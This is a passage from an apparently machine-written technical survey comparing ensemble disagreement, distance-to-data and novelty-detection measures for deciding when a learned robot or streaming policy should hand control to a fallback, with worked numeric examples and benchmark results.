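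The usual measure of disagreement is the variance. If member *i* of *N* predicts *f*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) in state *s*, and the average prediction is *f̄*(*s*), then

$$u(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert f_i(s) - \bar{f}(s)\right\rVert^2$$

Suppose five base policies for the dishwasher robot each predict how many centimetres to move the gripper to the right. For a plate, which they all saw often in training, they predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. The mean is 2.0, so the variance is

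$$\frac{0^2 + 0.1^2 + (-0.1)^2 + 0^2 + 0^2}{5} = 0.004$$

For a wine glass, which none of them saw, they predict 3, −1, 2, 0 and 1. The mean is 1, and the variance is

$$\frac{2^2 + (-2)^2 + 1^2 + (-1)^2 + 0^2}{5} = 2$$

Any threshold between 0.004 and 2 separates the two objects. The standard deviations are about 0.06 cm for the plate and 1.4 cm for the glass. If an action has several dimensions, their squared differences are added together, so the dimensions need comparable units.

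### Policies, critics and dynamics models

Disagreement among policies measures uncertainty about which action to take. Measuring it requires no reward and no trials in the environment, so Dodeja and colleagues could use it to estimate the uncertainty of a base policy that had learned only from demonstrations. But because policies don't predict the consequences of their actions, a one-centimetre difference among five of them gives the same variance in open air as next to a wine glass.

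When the members of an ensemble are critics, they disagree about how well an action will turn out. Hoel and colleagues' truck used this kind of ensemble, and *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues, 2024) uses one to decide how much weight to give the learned policy relative to a conventional controller. Critics can disagree in a familiar state if the future is unfamiliar. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that moves steadily to the right along a line, with no data from the middle third. The data include the states to the left of the gap, but the value of those states depends on what happens inside it. A good ensemble should therefore disagree to the left of the gap and agree to the right of it.

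The drawback is that a return combines everything the reward counts. Lütjens and colleagues point out that disagreement about the return wouldn't focus on collisions, so their networks predict only the probability of a collision. *BCPPO* (2026), which penalizes critic disagreement during training, cautions that this disagreement can come from unstable training as well as sparse data, and that neither proves an action unsafe.

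Dynamics models predict the next state from the current state and action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, measures their disagreement with the variance formula above. An ensemble of these models can also help separate the two kinds of uncertainty, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). There, the model predicts how random the outcome will be, which covers aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance across the members estimates epistemic uncertainty. Such an ensemble can flag an action before the robot takes it, whatever the reward is. However, the members may disagree partly about details that don't matter for the task, such as exactly how a towel will fold.

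### Keeping the members different

The simplest way to make the networks in an ensemble differ is to give them different random starting weights. *BCPPO* also applies random masks to the data, so each critic trains on a different subset of the samples. Lütjens and colleagues instead train each network on a dataset sampled with replacement from the full one. If the new dataset is as large as the original, it has about a 37% chance of omitting any given example, so networks often differ on rare events.

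A third method, randomised prior functions, comes from a 2018 paper by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer. Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks:

$$f_i(x) = g_i(x) + \beta\, p_i(x)$$

The network *p*<sub>i</sub> has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only *g*<sub>i</sub>. Where there is data, *g*<sub>i</sub> learns to compensate for the output of *p*<sub>i</sub>. Elsewhere, training does not make it compensate, so the members' outputs differ because their random networks differ. The constant β controls how much they differ. Hoel and colleagues used these functions in their truck's ensemble.

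The size of the disagreement therefore depends partly on the designer's choices. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for linear models with more parameters than data points. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the trained ensemble at a new input *x* is

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where *Px* is the part of *x* about which the training data contains no information. The variance is zero where the data fully determines the answer and positive elsewhere, as it should be. But doubling α quadruples the variance without any change in the data. This means that a threshold tuned for one ensemble may be useless for another, even if both learned from the same examples.

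### Agreement that comes from training

Critics are especially prone to losing their diversity, because each critic's training target includes a prediction of the next state's value. Suppose five critics predict values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for the next state, the immediate reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. If each critic uses its own prediction, the targets are 1.8, 3.6, 5.4, 7.2 and 9.0, with a variance of 6.48. If all five use the average prediction, every target is 5.4 and the variance is zero. Training then pushes their predictions for the current state towards the same value, even though their predictions for the next state still differ.

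*DNS* (2022) measured this collapse in REDQ, an algorithm that trains ten critics on the same target. In three simulated locomotion tasks, the critics started with different values and became almost identical after about fifteen training steps. A gate using their disagreement could soon treat nearly every state as familiar. *Why So Pessimistic?* found that, on the line with the gap, independent targets produced more disagreement where the policy was heading into the gap, as desired. In harder offline benchmarks, two versions with shared targets trained no successful policies, although their code differed from the independent version by only two lines.

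Members can also agree when epistemic uncertainty is high, because they have all learned the same best prediction from the available information. For example, suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a door opens 90% or 10% of the time, and nothing the robot has seen reveals the result. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on a problem with this structure. The best prediction is 50%, and all the networks learned to give it. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368, because trying the door would still reveal a lot about the coin. This result applies most directly to models trained across many simulated tasks. An ordinary ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset is closer to Young's linear case, where differences in the starting weights remain after training.

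### Members that agree and are wrong

Far from the data, members can make the same mistake. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains how this happens in networks built from ReLUs, a standard type of unit. These networks fit a curve with short straight pieces, and beyond the data they extend the last piece. If such a network learns *y* = *x*² from examples between −3 and 3, its prediction to the right of 3 is roughly 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36.

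Suppose five such networks extend the curve from the point (3, 9) with slopes of 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2. Their predictions at *x* = 6 range from 26.4 to 27.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Their average is wrong by 9. Both the disagreement and the error grow with distance here, but the error grows much faster.

Networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images may behave differently. *Exactness at Inference* cites Kang and colleagues, who found that the outputs of such networks tend towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, roughly the best single prediction for the training data. If every ensemble member converges to the same constant, disagreement could even shrink as the robot moves further from the training data.

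More members don't solve the problem. Write each prediction as the true value *y* plus an error *c* that all members share and an error *e*<sub>i</sub> of its own:

$$f_i = y + c + e_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_i - \bar{f} = e_i - \bar{e}$$

The error that all ensemble members share cancels out of the variance of their predictions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument about groups of judges that score responses, and the algebra is the same for robots. It concludes that finding shared errors requires an outside reference or extra assumptions.

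*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models with their actual prediction errors. When the actions came from a policy for the task, the rank correlation was 0.678, so high disagreement was a useful warning. With random actions, the correlation was only 0.027. It weakened when either the starting situation or the actions were less familiar. An untrained learner explores with nearly random actions, so disagreement may be least informative early in training, when the gate most depends on it. Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

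### Several good actions that look like uncertainty

A policy ensemble can also disagree when every member chooses a good action. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle directly ahead equally well on either side. Three of five policies steer left (−1) and two steer right (+1). The mean is −0.2 and the variance is 0.96, close to the largest value possible for actions between −1 and +1. This disagreement comes from variety in the demonstrations, and more data won't remove it. Averaging the actions would steer the robot almost straight at the obstacle.

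Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) studied this problem in *Diff-DAgger*, using robots that ask an expert to take over when uncertain. Their alternative to an ensemble is a single diffusion policy, which learns to remove noise from demonstrated actions and produces new actions by starting from noise. To measure uncertainty, the robot adds noise to the action it has just generated and checks how well the policy can remove it. The average squared error is the diffusion loss. If this loss is higher than for nearly all of the training data, usually for two steps in a row, the robot asks for help. Steering left and steering right can both have a low loss, because the policy learned to reconstruct both.

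The main test was a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. In one version, all demonstrations came from an expert that turned the block counter-clockwise. In the second version, half came from an expert that turned it clockwise. The policies succeeded in roughly half of their attempts, and a good measure should trigger a request for help in the attempts that failed.

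| Demonstrations | Measure | Failing runs with a request for help | Successful runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Five-policy ensemble | 100% | 11% |
| One expert | Diffusion loss | 83% | 92% |
| Two experts | Five-policy ensemble | 29% | 90% |
| Two experts | Diffusion loss | 100% | 52% |

When the demonstrations came from two experts, the ensemble missed most of the failures, although we might have expected more false alarms instead. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the varied demonstrations making the ensemble insensitive to truly unfamiliar states. This makes sense because the threshold was set from the ensemble's variance on the training data. If the members often disagree there, the threshold is high, and even a failing run may not exceed it. The threshold settings also differed between the two versions of the task, which may account for part of the change.

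These figures measure how well requests for help predict task failure and don't count damage separately. Lee and colleagues consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm, though, because the robot may drift far from familiar states.

Another remedy is to keep the ensemble but compare the members' whole ranges of possible actions. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) tested this on policies that use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in a series of small steps. At each step the network computes a velocity, the direction and speed of the change. If two policies have learned the same mix of left and right turns, their velocities should match, even if one goes left and the other right. Across ten simulated household tasks, disagreement in velocity had a correlation of 0.75 with the failure rate, compared with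 0.56 for disagreement in actions.

### Disagreement on a changing scale

A fixed gate threshold works only if the same variance indicates the same level of uncertainty throughout training, which is unlikely with critics. As the learned policy improves, its returns grow, and so can the critics' errors in predicting them. If predictions of around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 become predictions of around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the variance grows a hundredfold while the relative error stays the same. Hoel and colleagues' measure, which divides the standard deviation by the mean, is 0.1 in both cases. But it becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, even if the disagreement is small.

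*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes critic disagreement as decreasing over training. Some of this decrease should reflect learning, but disagreement can also collapse because the critics share targets, and the decrease alone doesn't show which is responsible.

Early disagreement still contains some information. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the disagreement between two critics within one training run on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Early in training, this disagreement explained 77% of the variation between tasks in how much Q-values differed across separate runs. Part of this relationship could be due to scale, since tasks with larger Q-values allow larger differences both between critics and between runs. The result also compares whole tasks, whereas a gate has to compare individual states.

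Dynamics ensembles can also understate the size of their errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the released ensemble of the uncertainty-aware robotic world model on recorded data from a four-legged robot. Larger disagreement went with larger errors, but even one step ahead, every ensemble's errors were larger than its disagreement implied. When predicting many steps ahead, the released program feeds the average prediction back to every member at each step, so the members keep restarting from the same point and their disagreement doesn't grow with the error. Letting each member continue from its own predictions partly fixed this.

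A correct ranking is enough for a gate if someone can tune the threshold against real errors, but not if the designer wants to use the standard deviation as a physical margin, such as how many centimetres to keep between the gripper and a glass.

### The cost of an ensemble

Training and running *N* networks takes about *N* times as much computation as one, although the networks can run in parallel. Comparing their outputs takes almost no computation. Werge and colleagues note that ten critics require only 45 pairwise comparisons, while running the networks takes millions of operations.

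Running an ensemble of small networks takes little compute. Lütjens and colleagues ran five networks 20 times each at every step, switching off a random selection of units each time. All 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds on a modest processor. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, adds variation without training more networks, but on its own it can underestimate uncertainty about new observations.

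Ensembles can add substantial computing time when the policies are large. On the block-pushing task, Lee and colleagues' single diffusion policy trained 5.1 times faster than the five-policy ensemble and ran 3.8 times faster. Keller and colleagues used a policy's uncertainty to choose new demonstrations for it to learn from. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, the kind of large robot policy that FIND used as its base. Over 15 rounds, maintaining a second policy and measuring the disagreement took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with about 15 minutes for their single-policy measure.

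### Substitutes that need only one policy

Several recent methods try to imitate an ensemble with one pretrained policy. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) approximates small variations of the model without retraining it. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, use a Gaussian distribution, known as a Laplace approximation, to estimate how much the weights in the policy's last layer could vary and still fit the training data. Each draw from this distribution is a slightly different policy. Their method, CoMP, calculates the spread of these policies' actions without running a large sample of the policies.

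CoMP corrects an error in an earlier method, BayesDiff, which treats the weights as if they were independent of the action they have produced so far. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a flow-matching policy takes *T* steps, each moving the action by 1/*T* of the velocity, and the uncertain weights give the velocity an error with variance σ². If the error were new at every step, the variance of the final action would be

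$$T \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{T^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

This variance approaches zero as the steps get finer. But a real policy keeps the same weights at every step, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out, and the variance is σ². CoMP tracks the dependence between the weights and the partly finished action.

On three simulated manipulation tasks, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the variance of thousands of sampled policies, while CoMP came within 0.2%. The sampled policies came from the same Gaussian distribution, so the comparison confirms CoMP's calculation but can't show whether the distribution is realistic.

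Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues therefore also tested whether the estimate could predict failures. They raised an alarm when it exceeded a threshold calibrated on 20 runs per task. On nine simulated household tasks that the policy hadn't trained on, the better version of CoMP correctly classified 79.4% of runs as successes or failures, more than any of the five other single-policy methods. On the three manipulation tasks, with altered starting positions, it matched the best of those methods, but ensembles of two separately trained policies did better.

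In another test, the team made the robot's instructions increasingly vague. The policy succeeded less often, yet the uncertainty estimates from the ordinary last layer barely changed. Earlier layers had probably discarded information about the wording that wasn't needed to choose a movement. When the team gave the last layer direct access to the policy's internal representation of the images and instruction, most estimates, including CoMP's, rose as the instructions became vaguer.

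Speed is the main obstacle to using CoMP in a gate. The better version took 1.85 seconds per decision with one large policy and 3.38 seconds with another. Even the fastest method in the comparison took half a second. Each decision covers a short sequence of actions, so the delay doesn't come before every action, but a robot often can't wait that long if something is about to fall.

Keller and colleagues' method is much faster. It compares the policy's internal representation of the current observation with those from its training demonstrations, so it is effectively a distance measure. On the ten household tasks, its score had a correlation of 0.77 with the failure rate, about the same as the two-policy ensemble's. However, counting the demonstrations of each task gave a higher correlation, 0.82. All of these scores mainly identified tasks with few or no demonstrations.

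A gate must recognize risky situations within a single task, which is harder. To test this, Keller and colleagues compared starting positions of the same task after some further training. Random ranking would put the position with more failures first 50% of the time. The ensemble did so 55% of the time, and the two versions of the single-policy method 57% and 61%. Chance explains part of the difficulty, since the same policy often both succeeded and failed from the same starting position.

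## Measuring uncertainty by distance to the training data

A gate can also estimate uncertainty by measuring how far the current state is from the states in the training data, without comparing several models. This assumes that a policy is less reliable in unfamiliar states. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reports that, in its robot experiments with a standard learning algorithm, training usually collapsed if the residual policy ever pushed the robot too far from the demonstrations.

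### The nearest-neighbour distance

Dodeja and colleagues use the simplest version. Each state has *F* features, such as positions and angles, and *D* is the set of states in the base policy's training data. The uncertainty of the current state *s* is

$$u(s) = \min_{d \in D} \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{F} (d_i - s_i)^2}$$

This is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance to the most similar state in the data, the nearest neighbour.

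Suppose the dishwasher robot's state has two features, the gripper's height in centimetres and its tilt in degrees. The data contains two states, (10, 20) and (30, 50), and the current state is (13, 24). Its distances to the two are

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{17^2 + 26^2} \approx 31.1$$

so *u* = 5. For another state, (10, 32), the distances are 12 and about 26.9, so *u* = 12. A gate with a threshold of 8 would treat (13, 24) as familiar and (10, 32) as unfamiliar.

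If an engineer records height in millimetres instead, the gripper at (13, 24) becomes (130, 24), and its distance to the nearest example, (100, 20), is about 30.3. The other state becomes (100, 32), and its distance is still 12. The order has reversed, although the physical states are the same. Adjusting the threshold can't restore the original decisions, because any threshold low enough to flag the state at distance 12 also flags the one at 30.3.

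Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the data makes the choice of units irrelevant. It also gives every feature the same weight, though, and a typical variation in the position of a wine glass may matter much more than one in the angle of the robot's elbow. The Mahalanobis distance goes further and accounts for correlations between features. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, use its square:

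$$u(s) = (s - \mu)^{\top} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average state in the data, Σ is the covariance matrix, and the small term λ*I* keeps the calculation stable. The formula measures distance to the average state, not the nearest example. If plates go on the left of the rack in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, the average lies in the middle. A gripper there gets the lowest possible score, even if no demonstration includes that position.

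The scale of distances can vary widely between tasks. For three tasks with diffusion base policies, Dodeja and colleagues chose starting thresholds for distance that ranged from 0.000045 to 0.0025, a factor of about 56. Their starting thresholds for ensemble variance on the same tasks ranged only from 0.2 to 0.5.

Within one task, distance to a fixed dataset has a more stable scale than critic disagreement, because it doesn't depend on a network that is still training. *SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu et al., 2024) counts this as an advantage over ensembles. But the distance doesn't reflect any later training of the learned policy. This suits the base-confidence rule, because the base policy isn't trained further either. A learner-confidence gate would have to add new experience to the dataset, and a single visit would then make a state look familiar, even if the learner had learned little from it.

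### How distance relates to error

Distance is a useful warning if errors grow gradually as the agent moves away from its data. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, make this precise with a Lipschitz constant *L*, the fastest rate at which the error can change per unit of distance. If *e*(*s*) is a model's error in state *s* and *d*\* is the nearest example, then

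$$e(s) \le e(d^*) + L\,\lVert s - d^* \rVert$$

They prove a version of this bound for a smoothed distance. Suppose the base policy's error is 0.2 cm at the nearest demonstration and changes by at most 0.1 cm per unit of distance. At a distance of 5, the error is at most 0.7 cm.

*L* is hard to find. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating it from pairs of examples, by dividing the difference in their errors by the distance between them. This statistical estimate is based on the region the data covers, but the gate needs the bound outside that region. The bound is also likely to be very loose in manipulation, where moving a gripper by a millimetre can determine whether it touches a glass.

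Even when *L* is unknown, distance has a clear advantage over disagreement. Far from the data, an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer, as the networks that learned *y* = *x*² did in the earlier example. But the distance to the nearest training example keeps growing regardless of what the networks predict.

Measuring uncertainty by distance to the training data causes false alarms. A policy that has learned to place plates on one shelf may do equally well on a slightly higher shelf, even though the distance is greater there. Suh and colleagues list this as a limitation, because their method discourages extrapolation even where networks extrapolate well.

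### Counting neighbours and searching for them

The nearest-neighbour formula uses only the closest example, so one stray recording nearby can make a state look as familiar as a thousand would. A common alternative is to average the distances to the *k* nearest examples. Another is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over every example and adds them up. States where the total is low count as unfamiliar.

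Density and distance are closely related. Suh and colleagues replace the minimum in the distance formula with a smooth approximation:

$$d_{\sigma}(s)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log \sum_{d \in D} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s - d \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + C$$

where *C* is a constant that keeps the result positive. Up to a constant, this equals −σ² times the logarithm of the kernel density with bell curves of width σ. With narrow curves, the nearest example dominates the sum. With wider curves, the number of examples nearby matters too.

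Computing any of these distances directly means going through the whole dataset at every step. Qiao and colleagues use a fast GPU search program, but they still describe the computation needed to search large, high-dimensional datasets as their method's main limitation. The Mahalanobis distance avoids the search because it needs only the data's average and covariance matrix.

### Why distance weakens with images

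Consider a camera image of 100 × 100 pixels in which a mug covers 10 × 10 pixels and is one unit brighter than the table. If the mug moves to a new spot that doesn't overlap the old one, 200 pixels change by one unit, and the distance between the images is √200 ≈ 14.1. It is the same whether the mug moved 10 pixels or 80. If the lighting changes every pixel by 0.15, the distance is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.15^2} = 15$$

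A slight change in the light therefore counts for more than moving the mug anywhere on the table.

Distances between states also become more alike as the number of features *F* grows. If the features are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the squared distance between two random states has a standard deviation equal to √(2/*F*) of its mean. This is 100% with 2 features, about 18% with 60, and only 1.4% with 10,000, where almost every state is about equally far from every other. The effect is weaker with real features because they are correlated; the pixels of a mug, for example, mostly change together.

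Dodeja and colleagues considered distance less reliable for images and used only ensemble variance in their camera-based test. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead measures distances in the internal representation of a network trained to predict what happens next. Two images with different pixels can then be close together if they lead to similar futures. Keller and colleagues' fast single-policy measure, described in the previous section, also compares internal representations. However, a network may discard the detail that makes an image unusual. For example, if the training data contains mugs and the network represents a wine glass as a mug, the measured distance will be small.

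### Distance between states leaves out the action

The nearest-neighbour formula gives the same number for every action in a given state. This is reasonable for deciding whether the base policy needs help, but it means the gate of Dodeja and colleagues allows corrections without checking whether they are unusual. The missing check is a more serious problem for a learner-confidence gate, because a learned policy can propose a wild swing of the arm in a familiar state.

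Adding the action to the comparison is an obvious remedy, and Qiao and colleagues tested how much it helps. They trained models of simulated walking and running robots on fixed datasets and let a policy act inside each model for runs of up to 100 steps. They then replayed the same states and actions in the real simulator to find the errors in the model's predictions. A good uncertainty measure should be high where the error is large. Their own measure is the logarithm of one plus the distance to the nearest recorded transition (a state, an action and the next state). The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the error, averaged over six datasets, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

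| What the distance compares | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| State and next state | 0.56 |
| State and action | 0.63 |
| State, action and next state | 0.83 |

On 12 of the 15 datasets, the full measure had a higher correlation than all three ensemble measures, by at least one of two kinds of correlation. Replacing the ensemble-based penalty in MOPO, an offline algorithm, with this measure also improved returns, raising the average score from 59.7 to 69.3.

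For a gate, however, the middle row of the table is the relevant one, unless the system also has a model that predicts the next state. On the same six datasets, the largest difference between the predictions of any two ensemble members had an average correlation of about 0.70, better than the 0.63 for distance based on state and action alone. The advantage of distance over ensembles therefore came from checking whether the predicted outcome resembled anything in the data. The distance formula and the number of neighbours mattered much less. Using 1, 5 or 10 neighbours gave correlations between 0.81 and 0.83.

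Comparing single states also misses timing problems. One fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* delays the robot's sensor readings by a few steps. Each delayed reading is an ordinary state that the training data covers well, so a measure based only on the current state can't detect the delay.

### Familiar states with bad actions

A small distance means that the data contains a similar state, but the action recorded there may be a bad one. Suppose trainee operators recorded the dishwasher demonstrations and often let mugs slip. The data then includes many states in which a mug is tilting out of the gripper. When the robot reaches such a state, the distance is close to zero, so a base-confidence gate lets the base policy act, and that policy has learned to imitate the operators' mistakes.

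The same problem affects safety directly. If a driving dataset includes crashes, the moments before a crash are close to the training data. An engineer could measure distance only to states from successful attempts, but this requires labeling which attempts succeeded, and a successful drive can still include a near miss.

### Learned novelty detectors

A novelty detector learns a compact description of the training data and flags inputs that don't fit it. The one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around a small region that holds most of the examples. It outputs +1 inside the boundary and −1 outside. A gate can use this output directly, without a separate threshold on a continuous score, but the designer still has to choose how tightly the boundary fits.

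Deep SVDD does something similar with a neural network that learns to map the training examples into a small sphere. An input that lands far from the centre counts as novel. *YRC-Bench* (2025) uses Deep SVDD to decide when a novice policy should hand control to an expert. An autoencoder compresses each state and then tries to reconstruct it, and a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar state. Mittag and colleagues point out that a powerful autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well too.

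These detectors can learn which combinations of features are normal, and with deep networks they can handle images. But they still measure familiarity, so if the dataset is full of dropped mugs, they will fail to flag a dropped mug, just as the nearest-neighbour distance does.

### Distance and ensemble variance on robot arms

Dodeja and colleagues compared the two measures inside the same base-confidence gate, during online training. Their scores count finished tasks and subgoals, so the comparison concerns learning and not harm. The results with diffusion base policies were:

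| Task | Demonstrations | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen Complete | only successful | distance to data |
| Can | several people, noisier | ensemble variance |
| Square nut | several people, noisier | ensemble variance |
| Kitchen Partial and Mixed | undirected | ensemble variance |

The last row covers the two datasets, described earlier, on which distance couldn't beat the base policy. For the first three rows, Dodeja and colleagues suggest that demonstration quality explains the difference. The kitchen demonstrations were good, while those for the can and the nut were noisier, which made the distance noisier too.

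The paper's other results allow a partial test of this explanation. Distance worked well for the Gaussian mixture base policies on block lifting and the can task, which also learned from noisy demonstrations, so distance can be useful even when demonstrations are noisy. These runs didn't include ensemble variance, so they don't show whether it would have done better.

Neither the number of features nor the variety of good actions that people demonstrate explains the results well. The kitchen has 60 features and the can and nut tasks have 23, so if the number of features were the cause, distance should have done worse in the kitchen, but it did better there. In Lee and colleagues' block-pushing test, demonstrations from two experts made an ensemble miss most failures. Demonstrations from several people should likewise have hurt ensemble variance on the can and nut tasks, but it was the better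 measure there.

The three kitchen datasets provide the best evidence that the data matters, because the robot, the features and the simulator are the same in all three. The problem with undirected demonstrations is that the operator's movements, which may be skilful, don't serve the task, rather than that they are noisy.

Tuning may also have affected the results, because each combination of task and measure had its own starting threshold and decay rate. On the nut task, for example, the threshold for distance decayed more slowly than the one for ensemble variance. Poor data convincingly explains the failures on Kitchen Partial and Mixed, but the noise explanation for the can and nut tasks remains a guess.

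### Three signals in video streaming

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared a novelty detector with two kinds of ensemble in video streaming, where a program chooses one of six resolutions for each few seconds of video. The learned policy, Pensieve, was fixed after training, so the study tested deployment and not online training. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple, widely tested rule. The score measured how pleasant the video was to watch, rewarding high resolution and penalizing pauses and jumps in quality. Nothing in the experiment could cause physical harm.

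They tried three signals for switching to the fallback:

- **Novelty detection:** a one-class support vector machine checked the average and spread of recent network speeds. The system fell back after three unfamiliar results in a row.
- **Policy disagreement:** five agents, trained from different random starting weights, each gave probabilities for the six resolutions. The signal was how far these probabilities were from their average.
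- **Value disagreement:** five networks predicted the future score of a single agent, and the signal was how far apart their predictions were.

For both ensembles, the system discarded the two outputs furthest from the average. It switched to the fallback policy when the signal's variation over the last five steps was too high several times in a row.

Comparing such different signals fairly is hard, because the threshold can matter more than the signal. A gate that rarely falls back looks good on familiar networks and bad on unfamiliar ones. Rotman and colleagues therefore fixed the novelty detector's settings first, then adjusted the thresholds of the two ensembles until all three gates had the same score on the kind of network used in training. That score was better than Buffer-Based's and worse than that of Pensieve without a gate. Because each gate reduced performance by the same amount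 in familiar conditions, they could compare how much protection each signal gave in unfamiliar ones.

The experiments used six datasets of network speeds. Two were recordings of mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four were random numbers drawn from different statistical distributions. Training on one dataset and testing on another gives 30 mismatched pairs. On most of these, Pensieve without a gate did worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes it did worse than choosing resolutions at random.

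All three gates improved on ungated Pensieve in their worst, average and median results. Novelty detection had the best worst case and the best average, which makes it the safest choice. Value disagreement had the highest best case, probably because it can leave Pensieve in control on an unfamiliar network where Pensieve still works. Policy disagreement had a slightly better median than the others, but its worst case was much lower and its average was below that of random choice.

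Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies. The agents would then disagree even on familiar networks, and calibration would raise the threshold above this level of disagreement. On an unfamiliar network, the disagreement might never get high enough to trigger the fallback. The value networks avoid this problem because they all evaluate the same agent. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but it matches what Lee and colleagues later found with two experts.

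One likely reason policy disagreement did well on robot arms is that Dodeja and colleagues trained their ensemble members to imitate the same demonstrations, which leaves less room than reinforcement learning does for each member to learn a different way of doing the task. Missed warnings also had different consequences. On the robot arms, the base policy acted a little longer than it should have and the learner lost some practice, while in the streaming system a failing policy stayed in control.

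The streaming test also suits novelty detection unusually well, because the datasets differ in network speed and the detector's input was a short summary of network speed. The detector also trained in under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each agent and four for each value network.

### Newer tests with injected faults

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare more measures, again with policies that have finished training. They introduce a fault partway through a simulated episode and check whether each measure rises. They score each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step after the fault has higher uncertainty than a comparable fault-free step. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

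Mittag and colleagues first tested eight measures on nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon lander. Kernel density averaged 0.730, the disagreement of a dynamics ensemble 0.720, and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. No measure was best for every fault. Kernel density was nearly perfect (0.997) when all sensor readings suddenly shifted, but no measure scored above 0.697 when readings were delayed.

The same team then extended the comparison to six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, report these averages over four kinds of fault:

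| Environment | Features | Kernel density | Mahalanobis distance | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.823 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.829 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.769 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.652 | 0.916 | 0.912 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.666 | 0.959 | 0.909 |
| Breakout | 128, from pixels | 0.693 | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| Average | | 0.715 | 0.827 | 0.864 |

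Ensemble disagreement did best on average, but results varied widely between environments. Kernel density, the tested method most similar to nearest-neighbour distance, did poorly on the robots with the most features. Mahalanobis distance did very well on the same robots and clearly beat the ensemble on the humanoid. Distance can therefore work in high dimensions, as long as the measure accounts for how the features vary together. However, the faults probably made detection easier on these robots, because three of the four disturb the sensor readings directly, and a disturbance spread over 45 features leaves more evidence than one spread over 6.

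The speed of the warning also matters. With thresholds that gave false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, the ensemble took an average of 27 steps to react to a fault, kernel density 47 and Mahalanobis distance 53. A simple model that predicted the next state and compared it with the actual one took only 12, and its average AUROC was 0.911. However, the comparison is only possible after the action has been taken, so it can't block the first bad action.

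These benchmarks test whether a measure detects broken sensors and motors. A gate in online training mostly has to detect when the agent lacks experience, even though the system is working normally. A measure that detects faults well won't necessarily do this well.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of uncertainty measure depends first on the quality of the data. If the demonstrations are purposeful and mostly successful, the base policy can probably handle familiar states, and distance is a stable measure that takes little compute. If many demonstrations are aimless or failed, a distance gate prevents the learned policy from correcting that behaviour. Ensemble variance can help if the demonstrations conflict with each other, but not if the demonstrators all made the same mistake, because the ensemble members will then agree on it. A gate that compares predicted values is more suitable in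 that case, since its critic learns from results.

Distance to the training data can work well when the input has a few dozen physical features and they are carefully scaled. For high-dimensional inputs such as images, distance has to be measured in a learned representation, and an ensemble may be simpler.

For tasks with several good actions, distance to the training data or a novelty detector is a good choice, because neither depends on which action a policy chooses. Disagreement among critics that all evaluate the same policy is another option. Disagreement among policies is risky for these tasks, especially if the policies learned separately by trial and error.

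A designer can also combine measures, but the right combination depends on the switching rule. If the gate reacts whenever either distance or disagreement is high, a learner-confidence rule uses the fallback more often, while a base-confidence rule gives the untrained policy control more often.

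## Setting the threshold and changing it during training

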